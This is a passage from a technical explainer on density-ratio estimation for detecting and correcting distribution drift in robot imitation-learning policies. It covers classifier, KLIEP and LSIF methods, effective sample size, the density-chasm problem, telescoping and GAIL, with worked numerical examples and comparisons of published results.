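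The last step works because d_demo(s) · r(s) = d_dep(s), and d_dep sums to one. This check would catch a forgotten class-size correction, which would make the average 0.1 instead of one in the example. If the average is slightly off, the developer can divide all the estimates by it. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) do this for ratios in particle physics in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, but warn that dividing by the average "does not repair local classifier bias".

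The check can miss a large error when a policy is well centred but erratic. If the deployed positions follow N(0,4), with the same mean as the demonstrations and twice the standard deviation, the true log ratio is 0.375x² − 0.69, so r is 0.5 at x = 0 and about 15 at x = 3. A logistic regression on x alone can only fit a log ratio that is linear in x, and because both densities are symmetric about zero, the best slope is zero. It therefore estimates r = 1 everywhere. The average estimate over the demonstrated states is then exactly 1, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated because every output equals the overall share of deployed states.

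Reweighting is a better test because, if the estimates are right, any average over the demonstrated states, weighted by r̂, should match the plain average over the deployed ones. Here the average of x² is 1 in the demonstrations and 4 in deployment, and weighting every state by 1 leaves that gap unchanged. Adding x² as an input to the regression would fix the problem. With real sensors, the developer has to guess which averages to compare, so Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara recommend reweighting checks in several dimensions at once and comparing several independently trained classifiers.

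### Fitting the ratio without a classifier

A developer can also fit r̂ directly. Two well-known methods represent r̂ as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on some of the deployed states, and choose the weights so that r̂ is close to r.

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, starts from the fact that r̂ · d_demo should equal d_dep. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average over deployed states of

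log d_dep(s) − log d_demo(s) − log r̂(s).

Only the last term depends on r̂. KLIEP therefore maximizes the average of log r̂ over the deployed states while holding the average of r̂ over the demonstrated states at 1. Without that constraint, scaling r̂ up would always increase the average of log r̂.

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, minimises the average squared error over the demonstrated states:

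E_demo[(r̂ − r)²] = E_demo[r̂²] − 2 E_demo[r · r̂] + E_demo[r²].

The last term doesn't depend on r̂, so we can drop it. By the reweighting identity from the previous section, the middle term equals −2 E_dep[r̂], which doesn't involve the unknown r. This leaves the average of r̂² over the demonstrated states minus twice the average of r̂ over the deployed ones, and we can estimate both from the samples. In *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) give a version with a closed-form solution. Its leave-one-out score, which measures how well the fit predicts each sample from the others, also has a formula, so a developer can tune the method without repeated training.

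Menon and Ong showed that KLIEP and LSIF both use losses for class probabilities, so they are closer to classification than they look. Their losses differ from cross-entropy in how they weight errors. The older approach estimates the density of each collection separately and divides one by the other, so it doesn't estimate the ratio directly. The developer can estimate each density with a *kernel density estimate*, which places a bump on every sample and averages the bumps.

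| Method | What it minimises | Cost of a small fixed error at r = 8, relative to r = 1 | Cost of a small percentage error at r = 8, relative to r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with cross-entropy, equal class weights | Log loss on the labels | 1/36 | 1.8 |
| KLIEP | Kullback–Leibler divergence from d_dep to r̂ · d_demo | 1/8 | 8 |
| LSIF | Squared error in r̂ over demonstrated states | 1 | 64 |
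| Two kernel density estimates | Error in each density separately | No fixed value | No fixed value |

LSIF did rather badly in simulations by Hines and Miles, although it looks like the natural choice when large ratios need to be accurate. They generated populations with 20 characteristics per member and estimated the density ratio between the whole population and the members who received a treatment, using 2,000 training observations. LSIF and KLIEP had mean absolute errors of 0.276 and 0.267. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, reached 0.265 with the least-squares loss and 0.171 with cross-entropy. Least squares also gave a higher root-mean-square error than cross-entropy (0.617 against 0.539), even though it is supposed to minimise that quantity. Hines and Miles suggest that least squares overfits the few large ratios in the training data. In a second simulation, where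 nearly all the true ratios lay between 0.82 and 1.21, the choice of loss made no clear difference to the trees or to neural networks.

On this evidence, cross-entropy is a sensible default for a monitor. Hines and Miles recommend it, along with one less common loss, when overfitting to large ratios is a concern. However, the simulated characteristics were independent and normally distributed, which makes them very different from camera images.

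### When is a ratio easier to estimate than two densities?

Much of what makes a density complicated can cancel in the ratio. Suppose the state in the one-dimensional example also contains nine joint angles. However irregular their distribution is, log r is still 0.5x − 0.125 if that distribution depends on x in the same way in both collections. A model of the ratio then needs only x, while a model of either density has to describe all ten coordinates. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara make the same argument for particle physics, where sharp peaks, long tails and detector blurring largely cancel.

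Division also magnifies errors where the denominator is small. At x = 4 in the example, d_demo is 0.00013 and d_dep is 0.00087, so r is 6.5. If the estimate of d_demo is too low by 0.0001, the estimated ratio is 26. A method that fits the density well overall may still make an error this small. Two density models trained separately also make unrelated errors, which don't cancel.

Arenz and Neumann give a more general argument, taken from earlier work, that a ratio must be simpler to estimate than two densities because the densities determine the ratio but the ratio does not determine the densities. The ratio does contain less information, but that doesn't prove that a given number of samples will estimate the ratio more accurately. Tomaselli and colleagues call the choice between densities and ratios an open question. They attribute the current preference for ratios to the wide choice of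 good classification methods and the possibility that the ratio is smoother than either density. They also caution that the fast learning rates proved for neural networks depend on extra assumptions about the function being learned.

Density ratios are also hard to estimate in high dimensions. In *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that KLIEP and an LSIF variant recovered the shape of the ratio with two variables but did much worse with ten. The number of bumps or other building blocks needed for an error of ε grows roughly like (1/ε)^(d/s), where d is the number of variables and s measures the smoothness of the ratio. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 and s = 2 give 10 building blocks with two variables and 100,000 with ten. Wang and colleagues instead multiply functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the variables. This would suit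 the example with nine joint angles, where one such function is enough. Neural classifiers can also find such structure, but they need a lot of data.

Estimating the two densities separately can be better when they have a simple known form. If both collections follow bell curves, the developer can estimate two means and two variances and calculate the ratio from them. In the second simulation by Hines and Miles, kernel density estimates gave the least biased weighted average of all the methods, although neural networks estimated the ratio itself more accurately. Estimating the ratio directly also doesn't help when the collections barely overlap, because little cancels in the ratio and the classifier has few examples near the boundary.

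A density model of the demonstrations can score the first image from the deployed arm, whereas the developer needs a batch of deployed states to train a classifier and has to retrain it when the policy's behaviour changes.

### Choosing the input

Everything above works for any input that the developer records in both collections. Arenz and Neumann list several inputs that imitation-learning methods compare: single states, state-action pairs, pairs of successive states, and whole episodes. Each type of input gives a different ratio.

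A lemma in Tasche's paper shows that, for any summary z of the state, the ratio for z is the average of r over the demonstrated states that share that value of z. In the earlier table of familiar and off-track states, a summary that is the same for both groups has a ratio of 0.95 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 8 = 1, which does not reveal the drift. Because the ratio for z is always an average of r, leaving information out of the input can hide a difference between the collections but cannot create one.

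Adding the action changes the question. The ratio for a state and action together is

r(s) × (probability that the policy takes a in s) / (probability that the demonstrator takes a in s).

If the policy visits a state as often as the demonstrators but pushes down there 60% of the time instead of 20%, r(s) is 1 and the joint ratio for pushing down is 3. The developer can therefore use the joint ratio to detect changed behaviour in familiar states, but harmless differences also affect it. For example, a network's commands may be smoother than those from a person's trembling hand, so a classifier could separate the two collections almost perfectly by jitter, whether or not the arm does its job. The weighted error rate in the previous section requires r(s), which leaves out the action.

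A short window of successive states can reveal changes in how the world responds. When a new batch of parts is more slippery, the positions and the commands may each look ordinary, and only the next position is unusual. The ratio for a state, an action and the next state equals the joint ratio for the state and action multiplied by

(probability of the next state in deployment) / (probability of the next state during the demonstrations),

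where both probabilities are for the same state and action. If a developer trains one classifier with the next state and one without it, the difference between their log ratios estimates the logarithm of this last factor. Under pure policy-induced drift the factor is 1, because the world still responds as it did, so the comparison offers some help in telling policy-induced drift from worn gripper pads. It requires observations that capture the whole state, and it combines the errors of two estimates. A camera change can also look like a change in the world's response.

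Longer windows capture pauses and repeated attempts, such as an arm that keeps pressing a part against the rim. But they also contain more variables, and an episode has only a few windows that don't overlap.

For policies that work from images, the developer must choose whether to give the classifier the raw image or the *policy features*, the numbers that an inner layer of the policy's network computes from it. A raw image includes details that are irrelevant to the task. If all the demonstrations took place in the morning and the log comes from the afternoon, the classifier can separate them by the shadows on the bench. The resulting ratio correctly reflects how the images differ, but the developer learns little from it about the peg.

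Policy features are fewer, and they suppress much of what the policy does not use. As Wang and colleagues note, a transformation that can be undone, such as converting millimetres to inches, leaves the ratio unchanged. Policy features therefore change the ratio only by discarding information, and Tasche's lemma applies to whatever they discard. Discarding shadows is useful, but it is harmful if the network has learned to discard something that matters, such as a crack in the part that no demonstration contained. Comparing the ratios from the features and the images can show the developer whether a difference between the collections reaches the policy.

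## How biased and how noisy are the estimates?

Whatever input the developer chooses, the classifier gives an estimate r̂ of the true ratio r. Suppose the developer could repeat the whole procedure many times with fresh recordings and deployment logs. The *bias* is the difference between the average estimate over these repetitions and the true ratio. The *variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. More data usually reduces the variance, but bias can persist however much data there is.

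### Errors from the model

A model that is too simple to represent the ratio has a bias that more data can't remove. The logistic regression in the previous section estimated r = 1 everywhere for a well-centred but erratic policy, and it would produce the same estimate with a million states.

A more flexible model has less bias but more noise. Wang and colleagues describe this trade-off for models that add up p fixed building blocks, such as bell-shaped bumps. Extra blocks let the model follow finer detail, but the noise grows roughly like √(p/n), where n is the number of samples. In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 required 10 blocks with two variables and 100,000 blocks with ten variables. With n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the noise is about 0.03 for 10 blocks and 3.2 for 100,000. With ten variables, the noise is therefore much larger than the 0.1 error that the extra blocks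 were meant to achieve.

Developers limit noise by *regularisation*, usually a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls the estimated log ratio towards zero, and so r̂ towards 1. In the one-dimensional example, where log r = 0.5x − 0.125, suppose the penalty halves the slope but r̂ still equals 1 at x = 0.25. At x = 4 the true ratio is 6.5, but the estimate is 2.6. The bias is largest for the states that the policy visits much more often than the demonstrators did, which are the ones a monitor is supposed to find.

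Overfitting usually has the opposite effect and makes the ratios too extreme. A linear classifier with at least as many adjustable weights as training states can separate almost any two sets of states. If 200 demonstrated states and 200 deployed states came from the same distribution, so that r = 1 everywhere, a classifier using 500 policy features would still classify every training state correctly. Its ratio estimates for those states would be close to zero or enormous, but it would classify only about half of held-out states correctly.

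### Errors from the data

Unequal sample sizes cause no bias if the developer corrects the odds for them. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, build the correction into the loss, so that the fitted function is the log ratio itself. The sizes still affect the noise. If frames are independent, the variance of the estimated log ratio for one kind of state is roughly

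1/k_dep + 1/k_demo,

where k_dep and k_demo are the numbers of times that state appears in the two collections. The pool in the previous section contained 1,000 deployed steps, with 40 tilted parts among them. Here is how the estimate of r = 8 depends on the number of demonstrated steps:

| Demonstrated steps | Tilted parts among them | Approximate 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 to 20 |
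| 10,000 | 50 | 5.3 to 12 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 5.8 to 11 |

With only 1,000 demonstrated steps, most of the variance comes from the five demonstrated examples. The last tenfold increase in recordings barely helps, because by then most of the variance comes from the 40 deployed examples.

Some states may not appear in the recordings. Suppose the deployed arm spends 5% of its time with the part on the floor, and none of 10,000 independent demonstrated steps shows this. By a standard rule of thumb, the demonstrators' true share could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The developer can conclude that r is at least about 170, but the data give no upper limit.

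A neural network will still produce a number. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, point out that a common type of network extrapolates in a straight line beyond its training data. They trained a small network on 1,000 draws from each of two bell curves, moved the curves apart, and report that the estimated ratio can fall far short of the true one where the denominator is close to zero. For the part on the floor, the size of r̂ would therefore depend largely on how the network extrapolates.

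### How many demonstrations is a weighted sample worth?

Even when the developer knows r exactly, the weighted error rate E_demo[r · loss] can be noisy because a few states with large ratios may dominate it. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted states that would give the same precision.

To derive it, suppose the n demonstrated states are independent and their losses all have the same variance σ². The weighted average, Σ rᵢ · lossᵢ / Σ rᵢ, then has variance

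σ² · Σ rᵢ² / (Σ rᵢ)².

An ordinary average of n_eff losses has variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = (Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ².

The ratio averages 1 over the demonstrated states, so for large n the numerator is close to n² and the denominator is close to n · E_demo[r²]. Therefore

n_eff ≈ n / E_demo[r²].

In the earlier table of familiar and off-track states, the mean squared ratio is 0.95 × 0.63² + 0.05 × 8² ≈ 3.6, so 10,000 demonstrated steps have an effective sample size of about 2,800.

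For bell curves the loss is easy to calculate. Let the demonstrated positions follow N(0,1) and the deployed ones N(δ,1), so that r(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2). Squaring gives exp(2δx − δ²). The average of exp(tx) under N(0,1) is exp(t²/2), and with t = 2δ we get

E_demo[r²] = exp(2δ² − δ²) = exp(δ²).

The share of the sample that remains is exp(−δ²), which falls very quickly as the gap δ widens:

| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Accuracy of the best balanced classifier | Share of the sample that remains | Value of 10,000 demonstrated states |
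|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 78% | 7,800 |
| 1 | 69% | 37% | 3,700 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.012% | 1.2 |

At a gap of 3, a developer learns about as much about the deployed error rate from ten thousand demonstrations as from a single deployed state with a known correct action.

When the state contains many measurements, small shifts in each can produce a gap of 3, because the squared gaps of independent measurements add up. If 36 independent measurements each shift by half a standard deviation, the total squared gap is 36 × 0.25 = 9, the same as if one measurement shifted by 3 standard deviations. The weighted sample would be nearly worthless even though no single sensor would look unusual.

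The developer also can't rely on the data to detect this problem. At δ = 3, most of the mean squared ratio comes from positions near x = 6, and 10,000 draws from N(0,1) will almost certainly include none there. The formula with sums, applied to the observed ratios, would therefore typically give an effective sample size of a few dozen instead of 1.2. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust a weighted average, but a high one is weaker evidence that the average is sound.

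### Neighbouring frames

The calculation above treats the states as independent, which neighbouring frames of a recording are not. The *autocorrelation* ρ is the correlation between a measurement in one frame and the same measurement in the following one. Suppose the correlation falls by the same factor with each further frame, to ρ², ρ³ and so on. For a long recording, the variance of the mean is then larger than for independent frames by a factor of

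1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.95 the factor is 1.95/0.05 = 39, so a thousand frames estimate the mean about as precisely as 26 independent ones would. Recording at a higher frame rate adds more frames but very little information, because it also raises ρ.

Some quantities do not change during an episode. If the peg stays in place throughout each attempt, 200 episodes give only 200 samples of its position, however many frames they contain.

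Autocorrelation weakens all the estimates above. If the presence of a part on the floor had the same autocorrelation as the example, 10,000 demonstrated frames without a part on the floor would count as roughly 260 independent ones. The true share of demonstrated frames with a part on the floor could then be as high as 1.2%, and the developer could conclude only that r is at least about 4, instead of 170. The same correction applies before weighting, so a developer should count episodes as well as frames, and resample whole episodes when testing for drift.

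### The density chasm

When two collections barely overlap, the classifier's task becomes easy but the ratio becomes hard to estimate. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the *density-chasm problem*. They measure the separation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio over the deployed states:

KL = E_dep[log r].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The familiar and off-track states differ by only 0.56 nats. Two unit-variance bell curves whose means are δ apart differ by δ²/2 nats, which is 4.5 when δ is 3. Rhodes and colleagues found that classification typically works well when the difference is under about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. A difference of 20 nats corresponds to a δ of 6.3 for these bell curves, or to 160 independent measurements that each shift by half a standard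 deviation. Differences between sets of camera images or long feature vectors could easily exceed this.

The reason is that cross-entropy hardly distinguishes between very large ratios. Suppose a deployed state has a true log ratio of 20 and the classifier estimates 10. With balanced classes, the classifier outputs 0.99995 instead of 0.999999998. The error adds less than 0.00005 to the loss, but the estimated ratio is too small by a factor of about 22,000. Gutmann and colleagues explain that many different boundaries classify about equally well, so the loss is nearly flat around its minimum and a little noise in the data can move the minimum a long way. They illustrate this with two ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions. As one is made wider, the loss flattens around its minimum, even though its overall scale stays about the same.

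Rhodes and colleagues show that limited data are enough to cause the failure. They compared two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. Their classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, and a grid search ruled out problems with the optimisation. With 10,000 samples, the estimated parameter was still far from the correct value. The KL divergence between the curves, averaged over the narrow one, is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rough guide and not a safe limit.

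Rhodes and colleagues found that, over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, so each further reduction of the same size required multiplying the data by the same factor. They relate this to a theoretical result by McAllester and Stratos that the sample size needed for a tight estimate of the KL divergence grows exponentially with the divergence in nats. Ignoring constants, a divergence of 20 nats would require e²⁰ samples, or nearly 500 million.

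### Why the weights diverge

Logistic regression shows how the failure happens. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) considers two normal distributions with variance 1 and means −m and m. Suppose demonstrated positions follow the first and deployed positions follow the second. The true log ratio of deployed to demonstrated density is then 2mx, so the correct slope is 2m and the correct intercept is zero.

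Suppose every demonstrated position in the training data happens to be negative and every deployed position positive. A classifier with a positive slope and no intercept then classifies every sample correctly. Increasing the slope always makes these predictions more confident and lowers the loss on every sample, so no finite slope minimizes the loss. If training continues, the slope grows without limit, and the estimated ratios approach zero on one side and infinity on the other.

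To prevent this, the training data must contain states from the overlap. At m = 3, a deployed position is negative with probability 0.00135, so the developer needs about 740 deployed positions to expect a single negative one. At m = 4 the number is about 32,000, and at m = 5 it is about 3.5 million. Choi and colleagues show that the number required grows exponentially with m².

Penalizing large weights or stopping training early keeps the slope finite. But with separable data, the penalty or the stopping time determines the slope, so two developers with the same recordings but different settings could report very different ratios, even though both classifiers would have perfect accuracy.

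### Telescoping and multinomial regression

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is *telescoping*, which replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. It creates intermediate collections between the deployed and demonstrated states and estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair. With three intermediate distributions d₁, d₂ and d₃,

d_dep/d_demo = (d_dep/d₁) · (d₁/d₂) · (d₂/d₃) · (d₃/d_demo).

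The intermediate densities cancel, so the developer needs only samples from them. Rhodes and colleagues create these samples by pairing deployed and demonstrated states at random and adding √(1 − α²) times the deployed state to α times the demonstrated one, with α rising from 0 to 1. Suppose the demonstrated positions follow N(0,1) and the deployed ones N(6,1). Choosing α so that √(1 − α²) is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 gives bell curves centred at 4.5, 3 and 1.5, all with variance 1. Each neighbouring pair then differs by about 1.1 nats, compared with 18 for the original pair.

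In the example with the very narrow bell curve, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also compared correlated pairs of variables with independent ones. A single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, or about 40 pairs. Telescoping was still accurate at around 80 nats, with 160 pairs.

Telescoping requires more training and more tuning, because the developer has to choose how many intermediate collections to create and how to space them. Another weakness, which Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge, is that each classifier trains only on its own two collections, but computing the product requires every classifier to score the same state. In the example, the classifier for d₃ and d_demo trains mostly on positions between −1 and 3, but has to estimate a ratio for deployed positions near 6. Rhodes and colleagues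 did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters.

In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han, Rhodes, Gutmann and colleagues (2023) found that distribution shift between the classifiers' training and their use can be a serious problem. They placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and trained a classifier on each of the four neighbouring pairs. All four classifiers were accurate on samples from their own denominator distributions but inaccurate on samples from the two original curves, where the product of their estimated ratios was also wrong.

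Their alternative is *multinomial regression*, which trains one classifier to assign each state to one of several classes: deployed, demonstrated, or one of the auxiliary collections. The classifier gives each class a score h, and the log ratio is

log r(s) = h_dep(s) − h_demo(s).

The single classifier trains on all the collections, so it never scores a state from a region missing from its training data. For the two narrow curves, adding one broad auxiliary distribution centred between them gave a much better estimate than an ordinary classifier did. However, the developer must find auxiliary distributions that overlap with both collections. This is simple when a state is one number, but much less obvious when it is a camera image. Blending two images produces something like a double exposure, which may be easy to tell from either original.

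Some evidence also suggests that extra classes are not enough. In *Classification Diffusion Models*, Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024) trained a classifier to predict which of many noise levels they had applied to an image. This has the same form as multinomial regression, with the noise levels as classes. When they used cross-entropy alone, the predicted probabilities were accurate only for noise levels near the correct one. A ratio between distant classes would therefore be wrong even though the classifier had a low loss. Yadin and colleagues also warn that small errors accumulate in telescoping. For example, if ten ratios are each 10% too high, their product is 2.6 times the true value. In their comparison, telescoping could model handwritten digits but failed on small colour photographs.

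They solved the problem by adding a second loss that penalizes errors in the classifier's gradient as a prediction of the added noise. Their method generates convincing images and gives a density for each one, but it depends on known noise at one end of the chain. To compare two sets of robot images, a developer would probably have to model each set against noise and divide the results, which brings back the problems of estimating two densities separately.

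### Changing the features or the loss

Choi and colleagues instead transform the states before classifying them. They train a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network, to map both collections together onto a standard bell curve. Because the flow is invertible, it doesn't change the ratio r. On two-dimensional bell curves centred at (0,0) and (3,3), the estimated ratios were noticeably more accurate with a flow trained in advance than without one. Training the same kind of network only to classify gave poor ratios, which suggests that fitting the overall distribution of the data matters.

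It is less clear why a flow should help with a real chasm. Because r does not change, its average logarithm doesn't either, so the two transformed collections are as many nats apart as before. Srivastava and colleagues make this objection and report that the method did not work well on their problems. The example by Choi and colleagues has a divergence of only 9 nats. A flow can give the data a shape that is easier for the classifier to work with, but it can't create overlap. It also has to model every dimension of the input, which takes a lot of compute for images.

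Another way to deal with the flat region around the minimum is to divide each gradient by its length, so that training keeps moving where the slope is tiny. Gutmann and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues that does this and also proves that an exponential loss can avoid the exponential training time. These results cover exponential families, a class of simple parametric distributions that includes the bell curve, so they don't guarantee anything for a neural network that classifies camera images.

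### Ratios that stay bounded

A developer who does not need the exact size of a large ratio can estimate the *relative density ratio*, which compares the deployed states with an equal mixture of both collections:

d_dep / (½ d_dep + ½ d_demo) = 2r / (1 + r).

Xu and colleagues recommend this version, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2013. It equals 1 when r equals 1 and always lies between 0 and 2. The denominator includes the deployed distribution, so it can't be zero in a state that the policy visits. A tilted part with r = 8 has a relative ratio of 1.78. If no demonstrator ever dropped a part, a part on the floor has a relative ratio of 2.

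The relative ratio is also twice the output of an ideal balanced classifier, since that output is r/(1 + r). It adds no information about the data and only rescales r so that the badly estimated values lie close together. Ratios of 100 and 1,000, for example, become 1.980 and 1.998. Converting back to r makes small differences large again: an estimate of 1.98 corresponds to r = 99 and 1.99 to r = 199. The relative ratio is therefore a sensible score for ranking states or plotting drift over time, but it can't replace r in the weighted error rate.

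### Iterated regularisation and projection pursuit

Two other remedies address the errors of ordinary ratio estimation more than the chasm. The first, from *Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization* (Gruber, Holzleitner and colleagues, 2024), reduces the bias from regularisation by fitting the model several times. The first fit penalises the distance from zero, as usual, and each later fit penalises the distance from the previous fit. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and a simple quadratic penalty halves it to 0.25. The second fit covers half of the remaining distance, which gives 0.375, and the third gives 0.4375.

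The "saturation" in the title is a limit on how quickly the error falls as the sample grows, not a classifier's outputs being stuck near 0 or 1. In theory, the error of a single fit falls no faster than n^(−2/3), even if the true ratio is very smooth and should be easy to learn. At that rate, a hundred times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of about 22. Two fits can reach n^(−4/5) on a sufficiently smooth problem, which would raise the factor to about 40. Saturation can occur even when the two collections are very similar, so a developer may face it without having a chasm.

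Gruber and colleagues used up to ten rounds, and the iterated versions did better on average on all their benchmark datasets. Each round reduces the bias but adds noise, so the developer has to choose how many rounds to run as well as how large to make the penalty. The theory covers kernel methods, which build the ratio from similarity functions centred on the data, and infinitely wide neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

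Wang and colleagues' projection pursuit method estimates the density ratio as a product of functions, each taking one weighted sum of the variables. This reduces the noise from having many variables. The method fits the functions one at a time, and according to their theorem, the error in each new function includes error left by the earlier ones, so poor weights in the first sum affect the rest. The developer also has to choose the number of functions, the flexibility of each one, and a penalty against overfitting. The method suits drift that involves a few combinations of sensor readings, but it does not add data in the gap between two separated collections.

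### Importance-weighted retrieval

Rough ratios can still be useful in robotics when only their ranking matters. Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, used them to choose training data. They had between 5 and 20 demonstrations of each new task and a large set of older recordings, some of which were relevant. Their method, importance-weighted retrieval, has four steps:

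1. Train a network to turn each pair of state and action into a short vector, or *embedding*.
2. Fit a kernel density estimate to the new demonstrations and another to the older recordings.
3. Divide the first density by the second, and keep the older examples with the highest ratios.
4. Train a policy on the new demonstrations and the selected examples together.

Earlier methods kept the older examples closest to any new demonstration. That distance is noisy because it depends on a single neighbour, and it doesn't account for how common each kind of example is in the older data. Many tasks begin in similar positions, so Behavior Retrieval, one of these methods, selected too many opening movements. On one task with a mug and a pudding, about 40% of its selection came from the first phase. Dividing the density of the new demonstrations by the density of the older data spread the selection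 more evenly across phases.

On a simulated task with a square nut and a peg, importance-weighted retrieval succeeded in 84% of episodes, compared with 69% for Behavior Retrieval and 1% for cloning the ten new demonstrations alone. On five simulated household tasks, it averaged 70%, compared with 64.2% for Behavior Retrieval. On three tasks with a real robot arm, it succeeded in 34 of 60 trials, compared with 13 for Behavior Retrieval. The difference is 35 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the average gain as 30%. But SAILOR, which compares short sequences of actions, did better at moving a toy corn cob, with 12 successes in 20 trials compared with 9 for importance-weighted retrieval.

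Only some of the gain came from using a ratio. When Xie and colleagues dropped the denominator and selected by the density of the new demonstrations alone, success on the nut task fell from 84% to 61%. Half of the older recordings for that task showed the nut going onto the wrong peg. On the five household tasks, average success fell by only 0.4 points, so most of the improvement there probably came from smoothing over many neighbours.

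In the household tasks, the smoothing kernels were four times as wide as a standard rule recommends, and halving the width changed the average success rate by less than a point. Wide kernels bias the ratio towards 1. In the one-dimensional example, smoothing both collections with a kernel as wide as the data would halve every log ratio. That is harmless when the developer only wants the top few per cent of examples, but it would make the ratios far too small for an error estimate. Kernel estimates also become unstable when the embedding has many dimensions. The method performed poorly with an embedding that had not learned to place similar examples smoothly, and Xie and colleagues did not test it as a monitor.

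### Drift that is easy to detect and hard to measure

Large separation makes a shift easier for a monitor to detect. At a gap of 0.5 between two bell curves, the ratios are moderate and 78% of the weighted sample remains, but the best classifier is right only 60% of the time. The developer would need about 200 independent held-out states to have a good chance of telling that from guessing. At a gap of 6, the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time. If the classes are balanced and nothing has changed, a classifier would label all 20 of 20 independent held-out states correctly by luck about once in a million attempts.

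A classifier can be accurate even if its weights are wrong. At a gap of 6, a classifier with the correct boundary but a slope ten times too steep is as accurate as the ideal one. For a typical deployed position, though, its log ratio would be 180 instead of 18.

Gutmann and colleagues give a more general form of the argument. For two equally weighted classes, the lowest possible cross-entropy, summed over the classes, is

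2 log 2 − JSD,

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their definition it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 log 2 when they do not overlap at all. A badly fitted classifier can only have a higher loss than this. With enough held-out data, its loss can therefore make the difference between the collections look smaller than it is, but not larger. A developer may be almost certain that the deployed arm visits different states from the demonstrators, and still be unable to say whether r is a thousand or a million in those states, or what the policy's error rate is there.

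## How is the density ratio used in adversarial imitation learning?

In adversarial imitation learning, a developer estimates the density ratio during training and rewards the policy for behaviour that brings the ratio closer to 1. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL needs a fixed set of demonstrations and somewhere for the policy to practise, usually a simulator.

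### The training loop

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state and the action at every step.
2. Train a classifier, called the *discriminator*, to tell these state-action pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Convert the discriminator's output for each of the policy's pairs into a reward, which is higher for pairs that look more like demonstrations.
4. Update the policy by *reinforcement learning*, which makes an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it.

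Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, it can correct the first small error in a chain. If moving the gripper two millimetres too far left often leads to a tilted part, and tilted parts earn little reward, the policy gradually stops moving too far left. Behaviour cloning can't do this, because it treats every step separately.

Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the policy. With equal numbers of pairs from both sources, the Bayes-rule derivation for single states carries over, and the ideal discriminator satisfies

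logit D(s,a) = log r(s,a),

where r(s,a) is the pair's share of the policy's steps divided by its share of the demonstrators' steps. Many later papers let D stand for the demonstrators' probability, which reverses the sign of the logit. The formulas below all keep the policy in the numerator.

GAIL's reward is −log D. If we ignore the action, the tilted part with r = 8 has D = 0.89 and a reward of 0.12. If later updates reduce r to 2, the reward rises to 0.41, and at r = 1, where D = 0.5, it is 0.69. The reward for the same tilted part is then almost six times its initial value, because the reward depends on how often the policy currently visits a state, not only on the state itself.

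Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that explains the demonstrators' behaviour and then trains a policy to minimise that cost. They proved that the two stages together are equivalent to finding a policy whose distribution of states and actions is close to the demonstrators'. Matching that distribution exactly would be a poor goal with limited data, because the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings, and most pairs are missing. GAIL instead reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is smaller when even an ideal discriminator has difficulty separating them. Training the discriminator lowers its loss, while training the policy raises that loss and brings the distributions closer together.

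Adversarial imitation can score much higher than cloning. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) reprints Ho and Ermon's scores for a simulated one-legged hopper. Cloning scored 51 and GAIL 3,614 with four demonstrated episodes, and 1,949 and 3,601 with 18. Some of this gap may come from the test. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) follows Ho and Ermon and others in keeping only every twentieth state-action pair, to make the tasks harder. Spencer and colleagues' cloned hopper came close to its demonstrator with 25 episodes.

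### Rewards and divergences

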